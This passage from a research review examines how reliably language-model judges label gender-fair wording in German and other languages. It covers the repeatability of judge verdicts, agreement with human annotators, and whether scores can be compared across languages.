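The tool sends the chatbot 150 German prompts, which are masculine, feminine and neutral versions of 50 situations. Schmidt and Hess illustrate the three versions in English with requests to describe the daily tasks of "an actor", "an actress" and "a performer". There are ten situations in each of five categories: work, professional roles, people and their characteristics, everyday situations, and prompts that give the chatbot a role such as teacher.

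Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then gives each answer one of four labels:

- *masculine* or *feminine*, for forms such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin";
- *neutral*, for forms such as "Lehrkraft" and "Studierende";
- *mixed*, for paired forms and inclusive signs such as "Lehrer*innen".

The mixed label covers forms that Piergentili and colleagues' prompts did not. Schmidt and Hess do not explain how the judge should label an answer that uses "Lehrkraft" in one sentence and "Lehrer" in the next, as must be common in longer texts.

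Two metrics summarise the labels. The *Gender Prompt Match* is the percentage of answers whose label matches the gender of the prompt. The *Gender Neutrality Score* is the percentage of answers that use neutral or inclusive forms, whatever the gender of the prompt. An answer with "Lehrer*innen" counts only towards the second metric, because no prompt is "mixed".

Schmidt and Hess demonstrated the tool on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Without a system prompt, the model had a Gender Neutrality Score of 12% and a Gender Prompt Match of 47%. They then told the model to avoid the generic masculine, to prefer forms such as "Mitarbeitende" (employees), and to use equal numbers of women's and men's first names. Its neutrality score rose to 42% and its prompt match fell to 24%. Some fall was inevitable, since a chatbot that always wrote neutrally would match only the 50 neutral prompts, or 33% of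 the total.

When Schmidt and Hess ran the judge again, 99% of its labels were identical. If they retested one set of 150 answers, one or two labels changed. The system prompt raised the neutrality score by 30 percentage points, or 45 answers out of 150, so inconsistent labeling cannot explain the improvement.

Schmidt and Hess give neither the judge's temperature nor the number of reruns in their retest, so the 99% can't be attributed to temperature zero. The retest also covers only the labels, and Mistral might well write 150 rather different answers if asked again.

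Schmidt and Hess report no rate of agreement with human labels. They checked the results by hand for plausibility, which would probably catch only gross errors. Suppose the instructions list "Studierende" as neutral, and the judge gives the same label to "der Studierende", which is masculine. It would probably make that mistake on both runs, and the retest would count it as a success. The 99% is therefore evidence only of repeatability, though Schmidt and Hess say it confirms the evaluation module's reliability.

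### Repeated runs in other labelling and judging tasks

Larger studies of repeatability use other tasks. Of these, the closest to labelling gendered wording is *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), in which judges read a text and chose between two labels, such as "harmful" and "not harmful". Biskupski and Kleber tested 12 models with three prompts each on 534 items, and ran every combination five times at temperature zero.

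The lowest agreement between runs for any combination was 95.54%. The prompt made almost no difference. Smaller models such as Google's Gemma 2 9B gave more consistent verdicts across runs than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, which is the judge in GenScore-DE. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that simpler models have less room to vary, but they did not test this.

Two other studies asked judges to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, with ties allowed. Both report a *flip rate*, but they define it differently. In Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. Ayyagari compares every pair of runs and counts the share of pairs that disagree. The same ten runs can produce quite different figures:

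| How ten runs split | Flip rate as Yagubyan defines it | Flip rate as Ayyagari defines it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 7 to 3 | 30% | 47% |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 56% |

Yagubyan used 29 questions, each with two good answers of similar quality, to make close calls common. At temperature 1, with 50 runs per question, the average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature zero, with ten runs per question, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1 mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts were evenly split.

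Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching, which is plausible, but answer order could also explain them. In the main experiment the two answers appeared in random order. If the runs at temperature zero also shuffled them, a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would flip even if its calculations were repeatable. A judge that labels a single German sentence has no answer order to shuffle, so 7.9% may overstate the flip rate for gendered wording.

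Ayyagari's study is much larger and kept the order fixed. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, ten times each at temperature zero, on two standard question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
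| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The most and least consistent judges come from the same company, so one model's flip rate is a poor guide to the flip rates of the company's other models. Part of the gap may be an artefact of caching, in which a provider returns a stored answer instead of calculating a new one. Ayyagari did not disable caching, which would make any judge look more consistent than it is and may have affected some judges more than others.

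Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and within that group about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Ayyagari treats the group as a stand-in for close calls. The 40% figure leaves out every comparison on which the judge was unanimous. With ten runs, a single dissenting verdict makes 20% of the pairs disagree, so the average for this group could not have been lower than that. The average was similar for all four judges, at 34% to 40%, so they differed mainly in how often they changed a verdict at all.

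Judges seem to change their verdicts more often when context is missing. On a third collection, MT-Bench, the judges scored answers from one to ten, and some of the questions were follow-ups shown without the earlier conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on which of two models did better changed between runs on 7.5% of these follow-ups, compared with 5.4% of opening questions. A judge of gender-fair language that has no rule for paired forms may have the same problem, although nobody appears to have tested this.

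Ayyagari also asked whether the judge's inconsistency changes conclusions. The study lists 15 expected results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro beating the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, based mostly on how companies position their models and on public rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs. Of the other three, one held in some runs but not others, and the judge's verdicts contradicted the remaining two in every run.

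Only 8 of the 15 results held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. Four results stopped holding when more judges were added, three because the judges picked different winners and one because Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in a single run. Some long answers were cut off, which may have exaggerated the disagreement on Arena-Hard. Even so, a researcher who ran only Gemini ten times would have missed most of the disagreement, which is one argument for using judges from different model families.

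### How a judge can repeat itself and still be wrong

A judge tends to repeat many of its mistakes because its training, its instructions and the sentence are the same in every run. When Qwen 2.5 72B had to give just a label, it called nearly every Italian sentence gendered. It would probably repeat nearly all of those verdicts in a retest, because near-ties between labels are rare when a judge favors one label so strongly.

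Norman and colleagues found this combination in practice. They ran 17 of their 21 judges three to five times per item with caching disabled, and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and also equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On MT-Bench, where the judges compared pairs of answers, Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha, 0.992. It also had the strongest preference for one position of all 21 judges, and it changed its verdict on 19% of items when the two answers swapped places. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons with objectively correct answers, its kappa against the correct labels was only 0.289.

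High repeatability doesn't imply bias either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 for repeatability on MT-Bench, changed only 3.5% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and reached a kappa of 0.841 on JudgeBench. Ranking by repeatability alone would put Qwen 3 8B slightly above it.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are especially relevant to GenScore-DE. Its repeatability was 0.954 on MT-Bench and 0.892 on JudgeBench. Its kappa was the fifth highest of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.465, but the second lowest on JudgeBench, at 0.283. JudgeBench covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, so the low kappa there doesn't mean that Llama is bad at recognising "Lehrkraft" as neutral. But these results show that neither high repeatability nor a good result on another task can replace a comparison with human labels on German text.

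### What repeated runs and voting can repair

A researcher can run the judge several times on each sentence and keep the most common label. Whether this helps depends on how often the judge labels that sentence correctly. The table gives the chance that the majority label is correct, assuming two possible labels and independent errors across runs.

| Chance of a correct label on one run | Majority of 3 runs | Majority of 11 runs |
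|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the judge gives the same label on every run for the great majority of items. Most of its errors are therefore likely to recur on every run, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs can't correct those. Voting helps when the judge labels a sentence correctly on most runs, but when it is usually wrong, voting makes the wrong label more likely to be the final one.

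Yagubyan estimated how many runs a stable vote requires by drawing small samples from the 50 runs at temperature 1. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 runs, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 questions where the judges' verdicts varied most between runs, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Verdicts vary less at temperature zero, so a judge should need fewer runs there. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, and Yagubyan did not compare the verdicts with human ones.

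Voting does not remove the influence of the prompt either. Yagubyan tested two judges on ten questions and found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases. Researchers cannot detect this by retesting with one prompt, so they should also try a second wording.

A few repeat runs are still worth doing. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three at temperature zero, with caching disabled, and Ayyagari recommends at least five. The runs provide a flip rate and show which sentences get different verdicts, and researchers can send those sentences to human annotators. They should also send some sentences that received the same verdict every time, because the judge's consistent mistakes will be among them.

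Once a few runs have shown that a judge is steady, a researcher will usually learn more by giving it new texts than by repeating the same ones. GenScore-DE's neutrality score of 42% rests on 150 answers. If the prompts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, whereas one or two changed labels would move the score by about 1 point at most. When ranking the ten models on Arena-Hard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbours. A perfectly repeatable judge would still have left 6 unresolved, because the uncertainty came mainly from the limited number of questions.

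## How closely do the judge's labels match those of human raters?

Agreement between language model judges and human raters varies widely, even within one study. On Greek translations by DeepL, GPT-4o's gender labels matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.85, which is close to perfect. On Dutch translations by another system, with the same prompt, kappa was 0.09. Much of this spread arises because the judge and the humans followed different rules, and only part of it comes from how well the judge reads each language.

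### Job titles in four languages

Both figures come from a study of sentences about people at work. For *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) wrote 510 English sentences that give no clue to anyone's gender. They started with one sentence for each of 30 occupations, such as "The assistant finished the work". In the United States, women dominate ten of these occupations, men dominate another ten, and the rest are mixed. Adding each of 15 adjectives in turn to these sentences ("The clever assistant finished the work") gave another 450. The last 30 sentences used "their" ("The assistant finished their work").

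DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the small open model EuroLLM 9B each translated all 510 sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, producing 8,160 translations. The three authors labelled each translation as female, male, neutral or error. Each author had native or C2 competence in the language assigned to them (C2 is the highest level on the European scale). GPT-4o then labelled the same translations. The table gives Cohen's kappa between its labels and the human ones.

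| Translation system | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

Seven of the 16 kappa values are above 0.6, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. In Greek, German and Spanish, kappa was higher for both DeepL and Google Translate than for either language model. One of those models was GPT-4o, which was also the judge, but a low kappa does not show whether it favoured its own translations.

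The prompt was much simpler than the ones Piergentili and colleagues wrote. GPT-4o received a list of translations without the English originals and had to return a table listing the person in each sentence and that person's gender. The prompt contained no worked examples or definition of "neutral".

### Why kappa collapsed in Dutch

The missing definition mattered most in Dutch. Hackenbuchner and colleagues followed Van Dale, the main Dutch dictionary, which marks many job titles "m/v/x" to show that they apply to men, women and others. They treated any title marked this way as neutral. Under that rule, "De slimme assistent maakte het werk af" (the clever assistant finished the work) is neutral. GPT-4o, however, labelled most of the Dutch translations male.

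Human raters labelled 60% to 75% of each system's Dutch translations neutral, excluding the sentences with "their". Disagreement about this one rule is enough to make kappa very low. Suppose a human labels 100 translations as 75 neutral, 15 male and 10 female, and the judge gives the same labels except that it calls all the neutral ones male. They match on 25 translations, and kappa is 0.12. The four Dutch values in the table are between 0.09 and 0.18, so the rule alone could account for nearly all of the shortfall.

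The human rule is defensible, because most Dutch job titles have no feminine form and some feminine forms mean something else. "Boerin", from "boer" (farmer), usually means a farmer's wife. But Dutch speakers don't all agree on which words are gendered. For *EuroGEST* (2025), a multilingual set of test sentences about gender stereotypes, two annotators labelled the gender of 100 sentences in each of several languages. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was relatively low in Dutch, where the difficult cases included "vriend" and "vriendin" (male and female friend) and "vrachtwagenchauffeur" and "vrachtwagenchauffeuse" (male and female lorry driver). The disputed labels were rare, so disagreement on only a few sentences may have caused the low kappa.

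An easy test would be to add the dictionary rule to GPT-4o's prompt. Hackenbuchner and colleagues do not report trying this, though they suggest more detailed evaluation prompts for future work. Until someone runs the test, the Dutch result is better evidence that GPT-4o wasn't told the rule than that it is poor at Dutch.

### Two meanings of "error"

GPT-4o also rarely used the "error" label. Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that human annotators are more critical and consider the grammar and meaning of the whole sentence. That may be true, but the humans and the judge also worked from different definitions.

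The human raters labelled a translation an error if it was wrong or if it mixed genders, as in "Der fleißige Reinigungskraft" (the hard-working cleaner), which puts a masculine article before a feminine noun. The prompt told GPT-4o to use the error label "if you see no person or gender". A cleaner is a person, so a judge that followed this instruction would have had to choose a different label.

GPT-4o could not have found some of the errors without the English originals. Translation systems sometimes mistranslated the adjective "stable" as the word for a building for horses, which produced an odd but grammatical Greek sentence about the nutritionist of the stable. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes turned "The firefighter finished their work" into a German sentence about several firefighters. The human raters counted this as an error, but nothing in the German shows that the original was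 about only one.

Whenever a human chose "error" and GPT-4o chose another label, kappa fell. This probably explains much of the low agreement on EuroLLM's output, which had the most errors in all four languages, up to 22% in Dutch. It explains little of the kappa of 0.42 for GPT-4o's German translations, because the humans labelled only 6% of them as errors. If about three-quarters of those translations were labelled male, a kappa of 0.42 means the judge and the human disagreed on roughly a fifth of them.

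Hackenbuchner and colleagues do not explain the remaining disagreement. The table format may be the cause, because GPT-4o labelled many sentences in a single answer. If it skipped a row, every label below it would be matched to the wrong sentence. This is a guess, but a researcher can rule this out by sending one sentence at a time.

### Neutral or gendered: 1,000 machine translations

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* gave GPT-4o much more help. It used the best of Piergentili and colleagues' prompts, which includes the source text and asks about phrases first, and added a version for Greek. Its comparison with human raters used only two labels, gendered and neutral.

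The texts were translations by five open models. Half came from English sentences with a cue to somebody's gender and half from sentences without one. Native speakers labelled 1,000 translations. The paper reports a sample of 250 per language, but the sampling it describes (50 translations of each kind from each model) would give 500.

The table also includes Qwen 2.5 72B, the second judge in the study. The column for the neutral label is calculated from the published figures. With two labels, every disagreement counts as one error for each label, so accuracy and macro F1 together determine both F1 values. The calculation assumes that neutral translations were less common than gendered ones, which is almost certain because the models often wrote gendered translations even when the English gave no gender cue.

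| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro F1 | GPT-4o F1 for "neutral" (calculated) | Qwen accuracy | Qwen macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Greek | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o was equally accurate in German and Greek, but its neutral labels were less reliable in Greek. The Greek sample probably contained fewer neutral translations, since Greek was among the languages in which the models were worst at producing them. A few mistakes would then lower the F1 for "neutral" more. An accuracy of 89% gives little assurance that a count of neutral Greek translations would be correct.

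With 250 translations, an accuracy of 0.89 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. GPT-4o is therefore probably more accurate in Spanish than in German and Greek, but the order of the three languages other than Spanish is uncertain.

In Spanish, Italian and German, these accuracies are within three percentage points of GPT-4o's results on professional translations. But GPT-4o caught only about half of the gendered sentences when Piergentili and colleagues tested it on Italian translations by GPT-4. The mix of sentences may explain the difference. GPT-4 had translated only English sentences without gender cues, and some of its translations were only partly neutral. In the newer sample, half of the English sentences stated a gender, and the models nearly always translated these with ordinary gendered forms, which are easy to recognise.

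*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* does not report the judge's accuracy separately for the two halves, but it is probably below 92% for sentences without cues. To study which parts of a prompt lead a model to translate neutrally, the team had language experts label the translations by hand instead of using the judge, to avoid noise from automatic evaluation. The experts also discarded translations that mixed neutral and gendered wording, which are probably the hardest for a judge to label.

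### Scores for inclusive Polish

When the label is a score, human raters and model judges may use the scale differently. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, one human evaluator and one model judge scored 114 English-to-Polish translations from 1 to 5 for gender-inclusive language. The judge was a 30-billion-parameter reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, prompted to assess whether the translation followed the inclusive conventions of a human reference translation.

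The judge's and the human's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.52, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.54. With 114 translations, the margin of error for the Pearson figure is about 0.37 to 0.64. The judge's scores therefore partly predict the human's, but they would be a poor guide to any single translation.

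Correlation also ignores a constant gap between raters, and here the gap was large:

| Translations | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| 57 with higher BLEU (closer to the reference wording) | 4.25 | 3.26 |
| 57 with lower BLEU | 3.58 | 2.95 |

The judge's average score was about 0.8 points lower than the human's. If a publisher accepted only translations that scored at least 4, the number accepted would depend on whether the human or the judge scored them, even if both ranked the translations in the same order.

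The judge's scores also differed less between the two groups than the human rater's did. The human rater found that 21% of the words that should have had an inclusive form lacked one in the first group, compared with 41% in the second. The human rater's average score fell by 0.67 points from the first group to the second, and the judge's fell by 0.32.

Some of the mismatch may come from randomness, because the judge ran at a temperature of 0.6. Averaging several runs might bring its scores closer to the human's, but the study does not report repeated runs.

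### Misgendering in 27 languages

The broadest comparison concerns a related problem, *misgendering*, which means referring to a person by a gender that is not theirs. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, had GPT-4o summarise 20 invented meeting transcripts in each language, both with and without instructions for avoiding misgendering in that language. Three native speakers per language evaluated the summaries in 27 languages, and GPT-4o judged them at temperature zero.

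The raters answered three questions. The first was whether the summary made a *gender assumption*, which means giving somebody a gender without evidence in the transcript. Of the three, this is the closest to using a masculine form for a person of unknown gender. The second was whether the summary made a *gender mistake*, which means contradicting a gender that the transcript states. The third was how good the summary was overall, on a three-point scale.

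| Question | Kappa between humans | Kappa between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Gender assumption | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Gender mistake | about 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Quality | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The human figure for mistakes is calculated from the other two and the reported average of 0.75. A rare label cannot explain the judge's low kappas, because the humans agreed well on the same summaries, with the same mix of good and bad ones.

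GPT-4o may have mixed up two of the questions. With earlier versions of the prompt, it counted assumptions as mistakes, so Sitaram and colleagues repeated the definition of a mistake several times. The kappa of 0.14 suggests the repetition did not fully solve the problem, although the low agreement could have other causes.

The disagreement affected conclusions about individual languages. According to the human raters, the instructions cut the overall share of summaries with gender assumptions from 70% to 24%, and the share with mistakes from 26% to 14%. But in Spanish, Hungarian, Ukrainian and Russian, the humans found more mistakes with the instructions than without them, while GPT-4o reported fewer. Each language had 20 summaries per condition, so one summary changes a language's rate by five percentage points, and the small increases in Spanish, Hungarian and Ukrainian may be chance.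 The Russian increase was very large, and a developer who relied on the judge would have missed it.

In languages with less training data, GPT-4o's judging errors also made the instructions look less effective than they were. It found too few gender assumptions in the summaries written without the instructions and too many in those written with them. In Welsh, it reported much more misgendering than the human raters did.

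Scarce training data explains only part of the gap between GPT-4o and the human raters. Sitaram and colleagues found that the gap depended more on the question than on how well-resourced the language was. For gender mistakes, the gap was largest in a middle group of languages that includes Dutch, Russian and Polish. They publish the rates for each language but give kappa only for all languages together, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether GPT-4o agrees with people more often in Italian than in Polish.

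### How far people agree with each other

Measuring how often two human raters agree with each other can be enough to show whether a judge's low kappa reflects a poor judge or a difficult question. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating* (2026), GPT-4o mini labelled the gender of the main character in texts that eight language models had written in several languages. Two people labelled a sample of 160 texts as male, female, nonbinary or unknown. The two agreed on 83% of the sample (kappa 0.73).

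When the researchers included GPT-4o mini as a third rater, Fleiss' kappa was 0.60. This understates the difference between the judge and the humans, because it averages over all three pairs of raters, including the pair of humans. Kappa was 0.63 in a version that treats every label as equally likely by chance. With four labels, this means that the average pair agreed on about 72% of the texts. Since the humans agreed with each other on 83%, GPT-4o mini must have agreed with a human on only about 67%, on average.

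Translation may account for some of this gap. The annotators read English versions of the texts, and a translation can add a gender that the original leaves open or drop one that the original marks. If the judge was given the originals, the gender cues in its texts sometimes differed from those the annotators saw.

Other comparisons provide even less evidence of agreement between human raters. Hackenbuchner and colleagues apparently had one author label each language, and they give no figure for agreement between humans. The Polish study had a single evaluator. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* does not report how many native speakers labelled each translation or how often they agreed. It does report high agreement (0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect) among people who marked the gendered words in professional translations, but that is a different task from labelling the uneven output of a translation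 model.

With one annotator, nobody can separate the judge's mistakes from the annotator's. Suppose half of the sentences are neutral, and two annotators each label 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. The annotators would agree with each other on 82% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.64. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with each annotator on 90%, for a kappa of 0.80, which is higher than the kappa between the annotators but still well below 1.

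With a single annotator, readers can also mistake a choice of rule for a fact. If a second Dutch annotator had ignored Van Dale and treated "assistent" as masculine, that person would have agreed with GPT-4o's label. The low kappa between the two humans would have revealed the problem before anyone attributed the disagreement to errors by the judge.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used model judges on several languages or on languages with few resources, includes a checklist that would reveal most of these gaps. Researchers can use it to check whether they evaluated at least some of the data with humans in each language, allowed for human disagreement, and documented the annotators' command of the language.

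### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The studies differ in almost everything that affects agreement:

| Study | Labels or scale | What the judge received | Humans per text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenbuchner and colleagues | female, male, neutral, error | translation only | apparently one | kappa 0.09 to 0.85 |
| *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* | gendered, neutral | translation, source and examples | not given | macro F1 0.87 |
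| *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* | 1 to 5 | translation and reference | one | Pearson correlation 0.52 |
| Sitaram and colleagues | yes or no; three levels for quality | summary and transcript | three | kappa 0.03 to 0.42 |
| *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating* | male, female, nonbinary, unknown | generated text | two | Fleiss' kappa 0.60 |

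Converting macro F1 to kappa solves only a small part of the problem. If there are two labels and mistakes are split evenly between them, kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus 1. On that assumption, GPT-4o's results in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* correspond to kappas of about 0.88 in Spanish, 0.74 in Italian, 0.70 in German and 0.60 in Greek. The average kappas from Hackenbuchner and colleagues were 0.69 in Spanish, 0.52 in German and 0.61 in Greek.

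The better prompt may well have contributed to the higher Spanish and German figures, but the texts and labels changed too. Hackenbuchner and colleagues used short sentences about one worker, while the other study used sentences from the European Parliament, often about groups. The number of labels fell from four to two, which removed the troublesome "error" label.

Even the ranking of languages by agreement depends on the texts. Greek has the lowest converted kappa in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* but the highest kappa on DeepL's translations in the other study. Showing that GPT-4o judges Spanish better than Greek therefore requires results for both languages on comparable translations.

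The two studies also define inclusive wording differently. The Polish prompt treats the paired form "członkowie i członkinie" (members, masculine and feminine) as inclusive and worth preserving. The instructions in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, read literally, classify an equivalent pair as gendered. A judge could therefore agree perfectly with the human raters in both studies while labeling the same kind of phrase in opposite ways.

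A correlation cannot be converted into kappa, because it does not show how often two raters gave the same score. Kappa can be undefined even when raters agree on everything. In *EuroGEST*, both annotators labelled every Estonian and Finnish sentence as genderless, so chance agreement was 1 and the formula would have required dividing by zero.

All of these judges are also old. The comparison from 2026 used GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and the newest judge was the Qwen3 model from 2025 in the Polish study. Current models are much stronger and would probably misread fewer sentences, but they would still have to guess what "neutral" means in Dutch if the prompt did not define it, and they could not detect a mistranslation without the English original. Hackenbuchner and colleagues have published their translations and human labels, so a researcher could separate these causes by running a current model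 on the same data twice, once with the old prompt and once with a prompt that states the rules and includes the English text.

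## Can scores in one language be compared with scores in another?

Suppose a judge labels 41% of a chatbot's Spanish sentences as neutral and 31% of its Greek ones. The chatbot may be worse at gender-fair Greek, but the judge could also create the whole gap by mislabeling a larger share of neutral sentences as gendered in Greek than in Spanish.

Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 sentences in Spanish and 1,000 in Greek, and 400 in each language are neutral. The judge correctly labels 95% of the neutral Spanish sentences but only 70% of the neutral Greek ones. In both languages, it labels 5% of the gendered sentences as neutral.

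| | Spanish | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Truly neutral | 400 | 400 |
| Neutral sentences recognised | 380 | 280 |
| Gendered sentences labelled neutral | 30 | 30 |
| Measured neutral rate | 41% | 31% |

These numbers are invented, but GPT-4o produced a much larger gap when Piergentili and colleagues tested it on professional translations, exactly half of which were neutral in each language. Its accuracy figures imply that, when it saw the source text and gave only a label, it labeled about 8% of the Italian translations and 49% of the German ones as neutral.

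A measured rate can differ from the true rate by at most the judge's overall error rate, and it differs by that much only if all the errors go in one direction. GPT-4o's accuracy in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* was 96% in Spanish and 89% in Greek, so the measured rate on those samples could be wrong by up to 4 percentage points in Spanish and 11 in Greek. If all the errors went one way in Spanish and the opposite way in Greek, the judge alone would create a gap of 15 points between the two languages.

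Comparing changes instead of levels solves only part of the problem. If a new system prompt raised the true neutral rate from 40% to 60% in both languages, the invented judge's scores would rise by 18 points in Spanish and 13 in Greek.

### The same answers in 25 languages

The broadest evidence on consistency across languages comes from judging tasks other than gender-fair language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges of question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. Together, the tasks covered 25 languages.

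Fu and Liu held the content constant by using datasets with the same questions and answers in several languages. The instructions were always in English and named the language of the text. The judges evaluated the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every answer in every language.

They then treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. They give the average as about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English ones best. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use.

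These kappas make some judges look less consistent than they were. Because every answer was supposed to be correct, a good judge would accept nearly all of them, which makes chance agreement very high. The last column below is calculated from the published acceptance rates and kappas.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
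| GPT-3.5, question answering | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summarisation | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question answering | 79% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-3.5 had a very low kappa, although its verdicts in any two languages nearly always matched. Llama was inconsistent by both measures. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, ran into the same problem with reference answers and attribute their near-zero kappas to the lopsided scores. However, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can overstate consistency when one label dominates. Researchers should report both kappa and raw agreement, and include texts that deserve different labels.

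*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested judges on 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, showing each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Agreement across the languages (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and 0.63 for the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. A strong current model can therefore be very consistent across languages, at least when each question has one correct answer. It may not be as consistent about terms such as German "Lehrkräfte" and Spanish "profesorado" (both "teaching staff"), because the grammar differs between languages and the rules for gender-fair wording may differ too.

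Fu and Liu also suggest taking a majority vote among three open models. They compare the vote with the worst of the three, and it was usually more consistent. It was more consistent than the best of the three in only two of ten comparisons.

### Strict in Italian, lenient in Hindi

Kappa shows that verdicts differ between languages but not which languages the judge treats more strictly. To measure this directly, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four judges score the same professionally translated answers from 1 to 5 in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest average scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. The highest and lowest averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

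Two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3 32B, showed gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points on two sets of questions. Greek was among the three most leniently scored languages in two of these four tests, and French was among the three most strictly scored in three of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied one pass mark to all languages, the share of accepted answers differed between languages by 14 to 33 percentage points.

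Researchers often validate a judge by checking whether it picks the better of two answers, and accuracy on that test was generally high in every language. The test would not reveal a difference in scale between languages, because a judge can rank systems correctly within Italian and within Greek even when it scores the two languages on different scales.

The judges received their instructions in the language of the answer, which may explain part of the shift. It can't explain all of it, because Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, which score answers without written instructions. Answers in languages with less text online generally received higher scores. The models were also less certain in those languages, but uncertainty did not fully account for the differences.

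The direction of the error also depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. In languages with little training data, it often accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Qwen3.8 27B more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English. Measuring one judge's strictness in Greek therefore doesn't show whether another judge is too strict or too lenient.

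### When the texts differ too

Chatbots write a new text in each language, so researchers rarely have identical content to compare. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) studied such texts in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in each language from the same settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language.

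Chung and Freienthal used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the judge's rankings of the six models matched between Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian (1 means an identical order, and around 0 means unrelated orders). Tau was at least 0.70 for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, they report -0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and -0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and conclude that judgements of coherence do not transfer between languages.

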